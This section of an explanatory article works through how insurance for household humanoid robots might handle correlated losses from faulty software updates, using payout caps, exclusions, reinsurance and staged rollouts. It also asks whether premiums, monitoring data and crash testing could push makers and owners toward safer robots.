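### Who carries the bad year

An insurer can cap what it pays for one event. If the cap is £500,000 and the update breaks all 1,000 robots, each household gets £500 towards a £2,000 repair. The cap lets the insurer survive its worst year, but a customer can't know how much the policy will pay without knowing how many others are claiming.

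The insurer can also exclude faulty updates, which lowers the expected loss by £20 and the premium by about £31. This may be acceptable for repairs, since most people who can afford a £15,000 robot can probably pay a £2,000 bill. Excluding liability too would be much harsher, because an owner who carelessly ignored a warning about the update could then have to pay a £200,000 award alone.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, leaves the customer's cover unchanged. Suppose the insurer pays the first £200,000 of losses from any one update and a reinsurer pays the other £1.8 million. The reinsurer's average cost is £18,000 a year, and it might charge twice that because it has to keep money available for a bad year. The extra £18,000 adds £18 to the cost of each policy, but the standard deviation of the insurer's loss from an update falls from £199,000 to about £19,900.

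The reinsurer can have the same problem on a larger scale. If it covers ten insurers and they all insure the same popular robot, one update could lead all ten to claim at once. The reinsurer needs to know which models and software versions each insurer covers, but the insurers may not have asked their customers.

Manufacturers can do more than anyone else to reduce this kind of loss. If a maker sends each update to 5 percent of its robots first and waits a week, a fault that appears within that week would break 50 of the insurer's 1,000 robots instead of all of them, a loss of £100,000. An insurer could offer better terms for models updated in this way, but it would have to exempt urgent security fixes, because waiting leaves the other 95 percent open to attack.

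Data from the robots could help with both scarce claims and correlated ones. Falls that hurt nobody are much more common than injuries. If 1,000 robots each fall five times a year, the insurer would expect about 417 falls a month. An update that made falls 20 percent more frequent would raise that to 500, an increase too large to be chance. The insurer could spot the change within a month, while detecting it from injuries could take years.

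But fall counts would have missed the kicks in Xiangyang and Urumqi, where the robots apparently stayed on their feet. Normal behavior also depends on the setting. The monitoring company Upstream told Hinton that identical robots will behave differently in a refrigerated warehouse than in a factory. A household may not want its insurer to know how many hours a camera-carrying robot spends in each room, even for a lower premium.

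### Whether a price can make robots safer

Madhok quotes the legal scholar Anat Lior, who describes insurers as "quasi-regulatory" because they can require customers to reduce risks. This would be easiest to try at the Chinese shows. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that almost anyone who could afford a robot could go into business with it, and that operators had no common standard to follow. The manager's park uses four trained operators, posts a safety officer at each show and clears people away before any large movement. An insurer could make those precautions a condition of cover and send someone to check.

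In a home, the premium has to provide more of the incentive to choose a safer robot, and the saving may be too small to do so. Suppose a softer, slower model halves the chance of a liability claim from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The expected loss falls by £25 and the premium by about £38 a year. Few people choosing a £15,000 robot will change their minds over £38 a year, especially if the faster model finishes housework sooner.

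The same saving matters much more to a manufacturer. A maker that paid for the liability insurance of 100,000 robots would save £3.8 million a year by selling the safer design. A maker under pressure to launch quickly, as Gruendel alleges Figure was, would also have to satisfy an underwriter who doesn't share in the profits from an early launch. So insurance probably improves safety more when the maker pays for it, or when an insurer refuses to cover a model at all.

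Insurance can also make people less careful. An owner who knows that the insurer will replace a broken robot may let it carry laundry down a cluttered staircase. The excess is meant to discourage this, but it usually applies to claims for damage to the robot and not to claims for injury to a visitor.

A more basic difficulty is knowing which robot is safer. The insurer would need about 47,000 robot-years of experience with each model to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 0.1 percent claim rate from a 0.05 percent one at the usual 5 percent significance level. By then both models would probably be obsolete. Until it has that much experience, the insurer has to base any discount for the safer robot on tests of how hard each one hits, how it falls and whether it can sit down when its power fails. British motor insurers already fund a laboratory, Thatcham Research, that assesses cars for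 this purpose. A similar laboratory for humanoids would be expensive for a market with so few customers, but it could start by dropping robots onto crash-test dummies, which takes only days.
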